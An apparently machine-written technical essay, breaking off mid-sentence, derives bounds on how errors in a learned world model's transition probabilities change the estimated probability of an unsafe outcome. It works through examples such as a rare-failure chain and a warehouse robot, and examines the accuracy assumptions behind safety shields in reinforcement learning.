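# How errors in a learned world model change the estimated probability of an unsafe outcome

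## The probability of reaching an unsafe state, and the ways a learned model can be wrong

A world model is a learned description of an environment that gives the probability of each next state after each action. An agent can use it to test a plan before acting. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes three uses: a planner can query the model while the agent works, a learning algorithm can train on imagined experience, and an evaluator can simulate a policy without letting it act. In any of these, someone may use the model to estimate how likely a course of action is to end in a state that the designers have marked as unsafe, such as a crash or an overdose.

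Errors in the model carry over into the estimated probability. In the survey's hypothetical case, a robot's model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path, which the planner then selects. A model can also overestimate the risk. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on correcting safety estimates during deployment, distinguishes estimates that are too cautious from those that are overconfident in unsafe regions, and treats the overconfident ones as more dangerous. Stating mathematically how far off the estimate can be, given the model's errors, requires a few definitions.

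### From an environment to a Markov chain

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Grand-Clément (2026) considers only finitely many states and actions in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calling this "the simplest setup where interesting things happen".

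A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Once the policy is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make, and the environment turns into a Markov chain, a process that hops from state to state with probabilities

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,P(s,a,s').$$

A learned model $\hat P$ gives a chain $\hat P_\pi$ by the same formula. The policy's probabilities are exact in both chains, so every discrepancy between them comes from the model. The largest error in any transition of the chain is no larger than the largest error in the model, because the chain averages the model's errors over actions. Chatterjee (2011) notes this bound in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, which treats a two-player generalisation of these processes.

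All this assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. If it depends on the whole past instead, the chain's states are entire histories, and there are infinitely many of them (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024, in the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

### The unsafe-outcome probability

The unsafe-outcome probability is the probability that a run starting in state $s$ enters $U$, the set of unsafe states. We write $h_H(s)$ for the probability that this happens within a fixed number of steps $H$ (the horizon), and $h(s)$ for the probability that it ever happens.

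The fixed-horizon probability can be computed recursively. With zero steps left, it is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. With one more step left, it is the average, over possible next states, of the value just computed. Adding a step never lowers the probability, and it converges to $h(s)$ as the number of steps grows. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes this iteration as the method of choice in most modern verification tools, although in the paper's version the policy can also vary.

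For an unlimited horizon there is an equation too. Some states are harmless: from there the chain cannot reach $U$ at all, for instance because the task is complete and the machine is off. Treat harmless and unsafe states alike as the end of the run. For the remaining states, in which the run continues, collect the probabilities of moving from one to another in a matrix $Q$, and the one-step probabilities of becoming unsafe in a vector $b$. Then

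$$h = Qh + b.$$

In words, a run becomes unsafe either on this step or later, from whatever state this step leads to. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) restates the textbook theorem that the equation has exactly one solution. The solution is unique because the harmless states have been removed. Otherwise, a machine that stays off forever would contribute the equation $h = h$, which any number satisfies.

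The solution is $h = b + Qb + Q^2b + \dots$, where the successive terms are the probabilities of becoming unsafe on the first step, on the second, and so on. Cutting the sum off after $H$ terms gives $h_H$. The entries of the sum $I + Q + Q^2 + \dots$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, are the expected numbers of visits to each state before the run ends. Each row adds up to the expected number of steps until a run ends in a state it cannot leave (the expected absorption time).

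A learned model has its own $\hat Q$ and $\hat b$. An error in $\hat b$ makes the model wrong about how dangerous a step is, and an error in $\hat Q$ makes it wrong about where the run goes and how long the run stays exposed to danger.

### The running example

Suppose a system has one safe state and one unsafe state, and the model's estimated chance of becoming unsafe is 0.00001 per step. Then $\hat Q$ is the single number 0.99999 and $\hat b$ is 0.00001. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the estimated risk is $1 - 0.99999^{1000}$, or about 1%.

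With no time limit the equation reads $h = 0.99999h + 0.00001$, so $h = 1$: a system that can fail and never finishes will fail eventually. (This is also why the classical perturbation theory of Markov chains, which Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott (2016), in *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains*, review, is of little use here. It bounds changes in the long-run distribution, and in this example the long-run distribution sits entirely on the unsafe state for any positive chance of failure.)

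If the run instead has no time limit and finishes successfully with probability 0.001 per step, the probability of an unsafe outcome is 0.00001/0.00101, again about 1%, and the expected absorption time is 990 steps. If the model has the danger per step exactly right but uses 0.001 for the chance of finishing when the true value is 0.0001, the true risk is about 9%. The whole error is in $\hat Q$, in a transition that seems unrelated to safety.

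### Rules about whole histories

Many safety rules don't specify a set of unsafe states. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an example from the Atari game Seaquest. The player's submarine must return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, a rule that no single position of the submarine breaks.

Adding a small memory to the state fixes this. A finite automaton, here with 31 memory states, tracks the time since the pick-up, and each new state pairs a game state with a memory state. The pair counts as unsafe once the memory reaches "rule broken". Goodall and Belardinelli show that the probability of keeping the rule is then 1 minus the probability of reaching an unsafe pair. The construction covers every rule that a finite automaton can check and whose violations show up after finitely many steps. Adding a step counter to the state in the same way lets the framework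 handle a fixed horizon or a policy that changes over time.

Adding memory states makes the state space larger. The enlarged process also reuses each learned transition probability for every memory state, so one wrong probability in the model can appear 31 times.

### Measuring the error of a model

The simplest measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcomes' probabilities. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) omits the half, while Goodall and Belardinelli include it but use a symbol that usually means the full sum. A bound copied from one convention into the other is therefore off by a factor of two. Total variation distance measures absolute error, the difference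 between an estimated and a true probability.

Relative error is the factor by which the two differ. Chatterjee defines a ratio distance between two models as the largest such factor over all transitions, in either direction, minus one. It makes sense only if the models have the same support, that is, if they agree on which transitions are possible. Otherwise it is infinite. An absolute error turns into a bound on the ratio distance after division by the smallest positive transition probability in the two models. (Chatterjee's statement takes the smallest probability from one of the models only, and that fails when the other model's is smaller still. For 0.00001 against 0.000001 the division gives 0.9, but the ratio distance is 9.)

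Divergences lie in between. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ of the true distribution $p$ from the model's distribution $\hat p$ is

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,\hat p_i^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the amount by which the model's average log-loss on real transitions exceeds the best achievable. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio $p_i/\hat p_i$. The divergence never decreases as $\alpha$ rises, because a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to outcomes whose probability the model underestimates.

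The table below gives the measures for a single step of the running example under different assumptions about the truth. In the last row the model also changes, and it assigns failure zero probability.

| Model's chance of failure | True chance | Total variation distance | Factor | Kullback-Leibler | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 2 | 0.000004 | 0.00001 | 0.69 |
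| 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 0.001 | 101 | 0.0037 | 0.095 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The first and last rows have the same total variation distance, though one model halves the probability of failure and the other sets it to zero. In the middle row, the model's probability of failure is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but this adds only 0.0037 to its average loss, so a good prediction score is weak evidence that a model estimates the probabilities of rare events accurately.

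By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance in each row is at most the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the middle row, this bound is 0.043 and the actual distance is 0.001, so the bound is very loose there.

### Where the errors come from

Some error in a learned model is sampling noise. In an example from Kueffner and colleagues, a coin with an unknown bias lands heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses, so the true chance of heads probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Even a perfect model would include the randomness of each toss, but the width of that interval reflects uncertainty about the bias, which more tosses reduce. This uncertainty shrinks slowly when the event is rare. If the true chance of failure is 0.00001 per step, a record of 100,000 steps contains one failure on average, but 37% of such records contain none.

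Systematic bias doesn't go away with more data of the same kind. Wang and colleagues trace it to several sources. The training data may come from other conditions, or from a policy that never took the action in question. The model's compressed internal state may omit a variable that matters, and they point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. Imagined runs make the bias worse because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. Sometimes the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters would reproduce the true environment.

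A model may also lack a transition that exists in reality. In Chatterjee's two-state example, a run that starts in the first state stays there forever in the model. In reality, it moves to the second state with probability $\varepsilon$ per step and never returns. The absolute error is $\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small, but the probability of ever reaching the second state is 0 in the model and 1 in reality.

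How serious this is depends on whether the support is known independently of the data. Chatterjee argues that it often is, because a system's designers typically know which variables a step can change and are unsure only of the probabilities. That seems fair for an engineered controller but much less convincing for a model learned from video of a street, where nobody has a list of everything that can happen next. Kueffner and colleagues note that without knowledge of the support, or a lower limit on the nonzero probabilities, no finite sample can exclude an unseen transition of tiny probability, and guarantees for an unlimited horizon are impossible in general. *On Learning Markov Chains* (Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati, 2018) also assumes a lower limit on transition probabilities when measuring the error of an estimated chain by divergence, because only trivial bounds hold uniformly without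 one.

Finally, errors may be correlated, meaning that errors in different parts of the model tend to occur together. If a robot's model underestimates how slippery the floor is, it underestimates the chance of a skid in every corridor. Suilen and colleagues distinguish rectangular uncertainty sets, in which the error at each state may be chosen independently of the errors at all others, from non-rectangular sets, in which the unknowns constrain each other. In one of their non-rectangular examples, a single unknown number fixes the probabilities for two actions in one state and for an action in another. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) observe in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* that learning methods typically quantify the uncertainty of each transition separately and ignore dependencies that come from shared hidden quantities.

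In the running example, errors at different steps are correlated even though there is only one safe state, because the run uses the same number 1,000 times. If that number is wrong, the error is in the same direction at every step, so the errors add up over the run. They would cancel out if each step had its own independent error with an average of zero.

### What the true risk could be

The model estimates the risk at 1%. What the true risk could be depends on what is known about the per-step failure probability of 0.00001. A test may have established that the model's total variation distance from the truth is at most 0.001 at each step. An engineer may be confident that the true chance of failure is within a factor of two of the model's. The only evidence may be a log of 100,000 steps with one failure in it. Or the agent may have compared thousands of plans and picked this one because its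 estimated risk was the lowest. Each case leads to a different range for the true risk, and some ranges may be vacuous, like the range from 0 to 1, which holds for any probability.

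## Proofs that start from the absolute error per step

Suppose a test has shown that the model's total variation distance from the truth is at most 0.001 at each step. To turn that bound into a range for the risk, we need to know how errors at different steps combine. For runs without a time limit, a few lines of algebra give the exact answer.

### An exact formula for the error

The true risk satisfies $h = Qh + b$, and the model's estimate satisfies $\hat h = \hat Q\hat h + \hat b$. Subtract the first equation from the second, then add and subtract $\hat Q h$ on the right:

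$$\hat h - h = \hat Q(\hat h - h) + (\hat Q - Q)h + (\hat b - b).$$

Collecting the terms in $\hat h - h$ on the left and inverting gives

$$\hat h - h = (I-\hat Q)^{-1}\left[(\hat Q - Q)h + (\hat b - b)\right].$$

The bracket is the one-step error at each state, meaning how far off the estimate would be if the model were wrong only about the next step. The inverse in front holds the expected number of visits to each state in the model's runs. The total error is therefore the sum, over all states, of the one-step error times the expected number of visits.

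Nothing in the derivation requires the errors to be small or independent of each other. They can be huge, and they can all come from one bad parameter. The formula does require that the two chains agree on which states end a run, and that every run in the model ends sooner or later. (Chatterjee's two-state model fails the second condition. Its run never leaves the first state, so $I - \hat Q$ is zero and has no inverse.)

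In the running example, the model uses 0.001 for the chance of finishing, and the true value is 0.0001. So $\hat Q - Q$ is −0.0009, the true risk $h$ is 0.0909, and the model's runs last 990 steps on average. The product of these three numbers is −0.081, which is exactly the gap between the estimate of 1.0% and the true risk of 9.1%.

The formula is exact unless $\hat Q$ is replaced by $Q$ in the inverse. That replacement makes the error linear in $\hat Q - Q$ and $\hat b - b$, which is accurate when the errors are small. But here the true chain runs for 9,091 steps on average, and the linear formula predicts an error of −0.74. Since the true risk is 9.1%, this implies an estimate of −65%. An analyst who has only the model would swap the roles of the two chains and use the model's own visits and risk throughout. That version predicts a true risk of 1.9%, which is worse in practice because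 it looks plausible.

### Absorption time as a measure of sensitivity

The exact formula leads directly to a bound. At each state, the bracket compares two averages of the same function, which is 1 on unsafe states, 0 on harmless ones and $h$ on the rest. Because that function stays between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most the total variation distance $\varepsilon$. The visits add up to the expected absorption time in the model, $\hat N$, so

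$$|\hat h - h| \le \hat N\varepsilon.$$

Swapping the chains gives the same bound with the true absorption time in place of $\hat N$, and the smaller of the two bounds applies. The model alone determines $\hat N$, which helps because the true absorption time is unknown.

So a task that takes ten times as long to finish is ten times as sensitive to a given error per step. The bound can be loose, though. In the example with the wrong chance of finishing, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0009 and the bound is 0.89, about eleven times the actual error. The model misplaced probability between "finished", where the risk is 0, and "still running", where it is 9%, but the bound allows for the worst case, in which probability moves between certain safety and certain failure.

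A similar additive bound appears in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025), which studies how little long-run reward a learning algorithm can lose compared with one that knows the environment from the start. For two models with the same support, one of its lemmas bounds an error term by half the span of a function (its largest value minus its smallest), multiplied by an expected hitting time and by the error in the transition probabilities. Boone measures that last error as the full sum of absolute differences, so half of it is the total variation distance. A probability of reaching some set has a span of at most 1, so in that case the bound reduces to expected time multiplied by $\varepsilon$, as above.

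The support condition matters more for Boone's purposes than it does here. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) uses another of Boone's lemmas, on the reward that a policy collects beyond its long-run average. The lemma requires the same support and an error that is small relative to the "generalized diameter", the worst expected time to reach the parts of the chain that a run never leaves once it enters them. A new transition of tiny probability can change which parts those are, and so change the long-run average. The formula for $\hat h - h$ avoids this problem by fixing the end states in advance.

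### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, the standard result of this type is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. It concerns the value of a policy, meaning the expected sum of its rewards, where each reward lies between 0 and 1 and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it. If the model has the rewards right and its transitions are within total variation distance $\varepsilon$, then

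$$|\hat V - V| \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

(Their own formula has $\varepsilon_T/2$ where $\varepsilon$ stands here, because they use the full sum of absolute differences.)

The proof is by recursion. In one step, the model misplaces at most $\varepsilon$ of probability. This changes the estimated value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because no state has a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining error is $\gamma$ times the error at the next state. Unrolling the recursion gives a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is why the bound contains its square.

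With a fixed horizon $H$ and no discounting, the same recursion gives $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$. The growth is quadratic because an early mistake can cost the reward of every step that follows. A probability of failure behaves better. A run becomes unsafe at most once, so the amount at stake never exceeds 1, and the recursion gives

$$|\hat h_H - h_H| \le H\varepsilon.$$

The number of states doesn't appear in this bound. Adding memory to handle a rule such as Seaquest's 30-step limit multiplies the number of states by 31 but doesn't change the bound, because the memory changes deterministically and the total variation distance at each step stays the same.

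Lobel and Parr object that the recursion adds the full $\varepsilon$ at every step, even for probability that the model has already misplaced. After enough steps, the probability it counts as misplaced adds up to more than the entire distribution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for instance, no value can exceed 100, yet the simulation lemma allows an error of 99 when $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01.

### Counting what the two chains still share

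The remedy is to track agreement instead of disagreement. The overlap of two distributions $p$ and $\hat p$ is $\sum_i \min(p_i, \hat p_i)$, the total probability that both assign to the same outcomes. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so at every state the two next-state distributions have an overlap of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Start both chains in the same state, with an overlap of 1. After $t$ steps, let $m_t(s)$ be the smaller of the two probabilities of being in state $s$. This is the probability that the chains still share at $s$. On the next step, both chains send that shared portion onward, and wherever their transition probabilities agree, it lands in the same place. Summing over states,

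$$\sum_{s'} m_{t+1}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_s m_t(s)\sum_{s'}\min\big(P_\pi(s,s'),\hat P_\pi(s,s')\big) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_s m_t(s).$$

The last step of the printed proof takes a maximum over states where it should take a minimum, but the conclusion still holds because $1-\varepsilon$ is a lower bound at every state. The proof can ignore any diverged probability that later lands in the same place again, because that would only increase the overlap.

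After $H$ steps, then, the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. Let a run that becomes unsafe stay where it is, so that "unsafe within $H$ steps" is an event about the state at step $H$. Then, by the definition of total variation distance,

$$|\hat h_H - h_H| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H.$$

We can also see this by imagining one run in the model and one in the real environment that stay identical for as long as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and until they separate they are equally safe. The two risks therefore differ by at most the probability that the runs have separated by the end.

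For discounted values, the same argument replaces the simulation lemma's bound by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

When $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the permitted error falls from 99 to about 50. The discounted form also covers runs of random length. Suppose a timer stops each run with probability 0.001 per step, and the model reproduces the timer exactly. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound on the error in the risk is 0.50, compared with 0.999 from the simulation lemma.

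Lobel and Parr show that their bound is tight, using the same pair of two-state processes as in Chatterjee's example. If the second state is unsafe, a run that starts in the first has a risk of 0 in one process and $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$ in the other, and the difference equals the bound. They also show that the simulation lemma is the linear part of their result for small errors, so no bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ can be tighter than the lemma's.

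Both bounds hold for every policy, provided the limit on the error holds at every state and action. They therefore still apply to a policy that a planner chose because it looked best in the model. By Lobel and Parr's argument, such a policy falls short of the truly best one by at most twice the bound, because the model may both overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

### What an error of 0.001 permits

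In the running example, the model's estimated chance of failure is 0.00001 per step, which gives a risk of 1% over 1,000 steps. If the total variation distance per step may be as large as 0.001, the linear bound is $1000 \times 0.001 = 1$, which is vacuous. The tight bound is 0.632, which is informative but far too large to certify a risk near 1%.

This result is not due to pessimism in the proof. A true chance of failure per step of 0.00101 is within 0.001 of the model's, and it makes the true risk about 63.6%. A test with an accuracy of 0.001 cannot distinguish a system that fails once in 100,000 steps from one that fails once in 1,000. The next table repeats the calculation for other errors per step, and its last column gives the highest true risk compatible with the model's estimate of 1%.

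| Error per step | Linear bound | Tight bound | Highest true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99996 | 99.996% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.632 | 63.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 10.4% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 2.0% |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 1.1% |

To certify a risk of at most 2%, the error per step has to be about 0.00001, which is some 2,000 times smaller than the risk. In general, the error per step has to be smaller than the tolerated risk by a factor of at least the horizon. The tight bound doesn't help, because it is noticeably lower than the linear bound only when both are too large to certify a small risk. At an error of 0.00001 per step, the linear bound is 0.01 and the tight bound is 0.00995.

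All of these figures assume the worst case, in which every step is wrong in the same direction. The bounds therefore hold however the errors are correlated, but they can greatly overstate the total error when errors partly cancel.

### How shields use these bounds

In shielding, a monitor checks each action an agent proposes and substitutes a backup action if the proposal looks too dangerous. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) do this check with a learned model in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield simulates many runs that begin with the proposed action and counts how many stay safe for the next $n$ steps.

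Their main theorem requires the model's total variation distance from the truth to be at most $\varepsilon/n$ at every state, and the shield to simulate at least $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2/\delta)$ runs. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The shield adds $\varepsilon$ to its threshold for the probability of staying safe. In the Atari experiments, the permitted risk was 10% and $\varepsilon$ was 0.09, so the shield accepted an action only when its estimated risk was at most 1%.

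For the 30-step look-ahead in those experiments, the theorem requires a total variation distance of at most 0.003 at every state. With the shield's 512 simulated runs, the guarantee holds with a probability of only about 75%. The shield also simulated only 15 of the 30 steps and relied on a learned estimate for the rest, which adds a source of error that the theorem doesn't cover.

The proof also allows half the tolerance for the model's error and half for sampling, based on an incorrect bound of $\alpha n/2$ on how much an error of $\alpha$ per step can change the probability. Lobel and Parr's two states are a counterexample. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $n = 10$, the risks are 0 and 9.6%, while $\alpha n/2$ is 5%. The proof compares the distributions of states averaged over all the steps, but the safety of a run depends on its steps taken together. The correct bound is $\alpha n$, so the model's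 error can use up the whole tolerance and leave nothing for sampling. Halving the permitted distance to $\varepsilon/(2n)$ fixes the theorem.

The same step appears in RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's later method for rules about whole histories. Their Proposition 3 requires a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon'/H^*$ at every state and action, where $H^*$ is a horizon long enough for any unsafe action's danger to show up. The shield then accepts an action only if its estimated risk is at least $\varepsilon'$ below the permitted level. The mistake matters less here. If the shield calculates the model's risk exactly, the model's error is at most $\varepsilon'$, so the margin covers it and the proposition holds. If the shield estimates the risk from simulated runs, it needs a margin of $1.5\varepsilon'$.

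RECREG's condition is very demanding over a long run, because the method also divides the total permitted risk among the steps. Suppose a total of 1% is split evenly over 1,000 steps, and $H^*$ is 30. Each step may then add a risk of 0.00001, $\varepsilon'$ can be no larger than that, and the model has to be accurate to about 0.0000003 at every state and action. To guarantee this, each state and action must be visited a number of times that grows with the square of $H^*/\varepsilon'$. Goodall and Belardinelli consider an even split typically too conservative, and in practice they deduct only each step's immediate risk from the remaining permitted risk.

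In their 2023 paper, Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption that the model is this accurate everywhere "quite strong" and suggest that it may be necessary only for the states that matter to safety. The exact formula supports this and also shows which states those are. An error counts in proportion to how often the model's runs visit the state, and only if it shifts probability between next states with different risks. An error about the colour of the sky, for example, has no effect if the colour makes no difference to the risk. But whether next states differ in risk depends on the true risks $h$, so the model alone cannot provide a complete list of the errors that are safe to ignore.

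A neural world model also raises the question of how to establish a limit on the total variation distance. The 2023 shield uses DreamerV3, which compresses the history of images and actions into an internal state and predicts the next one. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if this internal state retains everything the history reveals about the true state, the divergence between the predicted and actual next states of the environment is at most the divergence between the predicted and actual next internal states. Training DreamerV3 reduces the second divergence, which is a fair reason to expect that it reduces the first as well, but this doesn't give a number to compare with $\varepsilon/n$.

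### Inferring a model's error from an agent's failures

The linear bound also implies that if a model's estimate of an outcome's probability is far off, the model must have a large error somewhere. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this in *World Models in Pieces* to draw conclusions about a model from an agent's behaviour.

Suppose the best possible policy would reach a goal with probability $G$, and the agent's own probability of success is below $(1-\kappa)G$. Suppose also that the agent's behaviour makes sense according to some model, in that its success probability there is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable in that model, with $\delta$ smaller than $\kappa$. Let $\Delta$ be the model's largest total variation error at any state and action. Over $n$ steps, the model is wrong by at most $n\Delta$ about the agent's chance of success, and by at most $n\Delta$ about the best achievable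 chance. The agent's true chance is therefore at least $(1-\delta)(G - n\Delta) - n\Delta$. Since it is also below $(1-\kappa)G$,

$$\Delta > \frac{(\kappa-\delta)\,G}{(2-\delta)\,n}.$$

For example, suppose the best policy succeeds 90% of the time within 30 steps, and the agent, acting optimally according to its model, succeeds less than half as often. Then the model's error exceeds 0.0075 at some state and action. Replacing $n\Delta$ with Lobel and Parr's tight bound raises this figure to about 0.0085. In either case, the model would be too inaccurate for a shield with a tolerance of 0.1 over 30 steps, which needs an error of at most 0.0033.

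The inequality locates the error only roughly, because it applies to a whole next-state distribution and the discrepancy may be spread over many next states. The theorem's version for a single transition probability concerns a model that Lu and colleagues construct by putting the entire discrepancy in one place. They also acknowledge that an agent may fail because it plans badly, in which case its failures provide no information about its model.

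The inequality also requires $n$ to be the number of steps within which the goal succeeds or fails. The paper defines $n$ as the number of sub-goals in a sequence, but a sub-goal of the form "eventually reach this state" can take any number of steps. The inequality is false under that definition. For example, an agent might choose to wait in a state where waiting never leads to the goal and another action would. If its model assigns waiting a one-in-a-million chance per step of reaching the goal, then waiting forever succeeds with probability 1 in the model and 0 in reality, even though there is only one sub-goal and the model's largest error is one in a million.

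Lu and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, that success at suitable goals implies an accurate transition probability. Their procedure asks the agent to choose between two goals: making a transition occur exactly $r$ times in $n$ attempts, or exactly $r+1$ times. The value of $r$ at which the agent changes its choice reveals the probability it implicitly uses. For an agent that never chooses wrongly, this estimate is within $1/(2(n+1))$ of the truth. With 100 attempts per goal, that is about half a percentage point, which is accurate enough for the key-and-door mazes in their experiments. The running example needs an accuracy of 0.00001, which would take about 50,000 attempts per goal.

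## Proofs that start from the relative error of each transition

Knowing every transition probability to within 0.001 gives almost no information about a transition whose probability is 0.00001. Knowing each probability to within a factor of two gives much more information about rare transitions, though perhaps less about common ones. Mathematicians first worked out what such relative error bounds imply for a related quantity, the long-run distribution of a Markov chain, which gives the share of time that an endless run spends in each state.

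### From long-run distributions to the risk of a run

The classical bounds on long-run distributions use absolute errors. In 1968 Schweitzer wrote the change in the distribution as the product of the long-run distribution of one chain, the errors in the transition probabilities, and a matrix computed from the other chain. The formula for $\hat h - h$ in the previous section has the same structure. Later authors replaced the matrix with a single number, the condition number, which is multiplied by the size of the errors to give a bound. *On Optimal Condition Numbers For Markov Chains* (Kirkland, Neumann and Sze, 2008) lists eight condition numbers. It shows that the one by Cho and Meyer, which uses the average time to get from one state to another, is the smallest that can bound the error at the worst-affected state.

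Even the best condition number can be very large. For example, suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.00001 per step and, once broken, returns to service with probability 0.001 per step. In the long run it is broken about 1% of the time. Its condition number is 495, by a formula that Abbas and colleagues give for two-state chains, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance can change the long-run share of time it is broken by at most $990\varepsilon$. (The expected absorption time in the running example is also 990 steps, for the same reason.) If both probabilities are accurate only to within a factor of two, $\varepsilon$ can be as large as 0.001. The bound is then 0.99, which is practically vacuous because a share can't change by more than 1.

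O'Cinneide (1993), in *Entrywise perturbation theory and error analysis for Markov chains*, compared the probabilities by their ratios instead. Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014) restate O'Cinneide's theorem in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*. If two chains have the same support, and their probabilities of moving between different states each differ by at most a factor $r$, then their long-run probabilities each differ by at most a fixed power of $r$, with no condition number in the bound. For the machine the power is 2, so an error of up to a factor of two in each of these probabilities can raise the broken share from 1% to at most 4%, and the true worst case is 3.8%.

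(Thiede and colleagues print the number of states, $L$, as the exponent. The correct exponent is $2(L-1)$, which is the same for two states but larger for three. Suppose that three states lie in a row, with a probability of 0.1 of moving right and 0.001 of moving left. Halving the first and doubling the second multiplies the long-run share of the leftmost state by 15.5, which is more than $2^3$ but less than $2^4$.)

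To extend these results to the probability of an unsafe outcome, the analyst sends each run back to its starting state when it ends. The resulting chain goes on forever, and the risk $h$ is the fraction of its runs that end unsafely. The transitions back to the start contain no error, because the analyst chose them.

### A formula without subtraction

When the relative error of each transition probability is small, the relative error of the probability of ending in a particular state can be bounded. The bound follows from a formula in Freidlin and Wentzell's 1984 book on random perturbations of dynamical systems, which expresses that probability as a ratio of two sums of non-negative terms.

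To apply it, select one outgoing transition from every state in which the run continues. Discard the selection if its transitions form a cycle. In any selection that remains, following the transitions from any state leads to the end of a run. The weight of a selection is the product of its transition probabilities. Then

$$h(s) = \frac{\text{total weight of the selections that lead from } s \text{ to an unsafe state}}{\text{total weight of all selections without a cycle}}.$$

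*Random spanning forests, Markov matrix spectra and well distributed points* (2013) proves this with Wilson's algorithm, which draws a selection at random with probability proportional to its weight. The algorithm runs the chain from $s$ until it ends, erases loops from the path, and then does the same from each state not yet covered. The first path ends where an ordinary run from $s$ would, so the fraction of the weight that leads from $s$ to an unsafe state equals the risk. *Tree formulas, mean first passage times and Kemeny's constant* (2016) also gives a combinatorial proof.

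For example, suppose a robot works on a warehouse floor and sometimes uses a ramp. On the floor, its chance per step of moving to the ramp is 0.1 and its chance of finishing the job is 0.01. On the ramp, its chance of returning to the floor is 0.5 and its chance of falling off is 0.0001. Otherwise it stays where it is. There are four possible selections:

| From the floor | From the ramp | Weight |
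|---|---|---|
| Finish | Return to the floor | 0.005 |
| Finish | Fall | 0.000001 |
| Go to the ramp | Fall | 0.00001 |
| Go to the ramp | Return to the floor | Discarded (cycle) |

Only the third selection leads from the floor to a fall. The risk for a robot on the floor is therefore 0.00001/0.005011, or 0.20%.

Solving $h = Qh + b$ in the usual way gives the same answer, but the denominator then appears as $0.11 \times 0.5001 - 0.1 \times 0.5$, which is $0.055011 - 0.05$. The 0.05 is exactly the weight of the discarded cycle, which is also part of the 0.055011, so its error cancels. Without this cancellation, a 10% error in the 0.05 would be about as large as the whole difference, which is why the risk looks extremely sensitive to model errors in this form. The Freidlin-Wentzell formula leaves the cycle out from the start.

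(Chatterjee prints a version whose numerator also admits selections with a cycle among states that the path from $s$ never visits. That version can give a probability of 2. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem he derives from it, because the proof uses only the fact that both sums have non-negative terms.)

### From each transition to the whole run

Now suppose that every probability of moving to a different state is right within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, and let $n$ be the number of non-absorbing states. Each weight is a product of $n$ probabilities, so it is right within $(1+\varepsilon)^n$. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as accurate as its least accurate term, so the same holds for the numerator and the denominator. In the worst case, one is too high and the other too low, which gives

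$$(1+\varepsilon)^{-2n} \;\le\; \frac{\hat h(s)}{h(s)} \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)^{2n}.$$

The length of the run doesn't appear in this bound. The bound holds however the errors are correlated, because the proof covers the case where they all change the estimate in the same direction.

If the warehouse probabilities are right within 10%, the bound is a factor of $1.1^4$, or 1.46, so the true risk is at most 0.292%. The worst combination of errors gives a risk within 0.001 percentage points of that limit. The absolute bound is much looser here. A 10% error in the chance of returning from the ramp is a total variation distance of 0.05, and the expected absorption time is about 120 steps, so $\hat N\varepsilon$ is 6.

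Chatterjee's theorem gives the result as an absolute difference. For two chains with the same support and a set of states $S$, the probabilities of an outcome differ by at most

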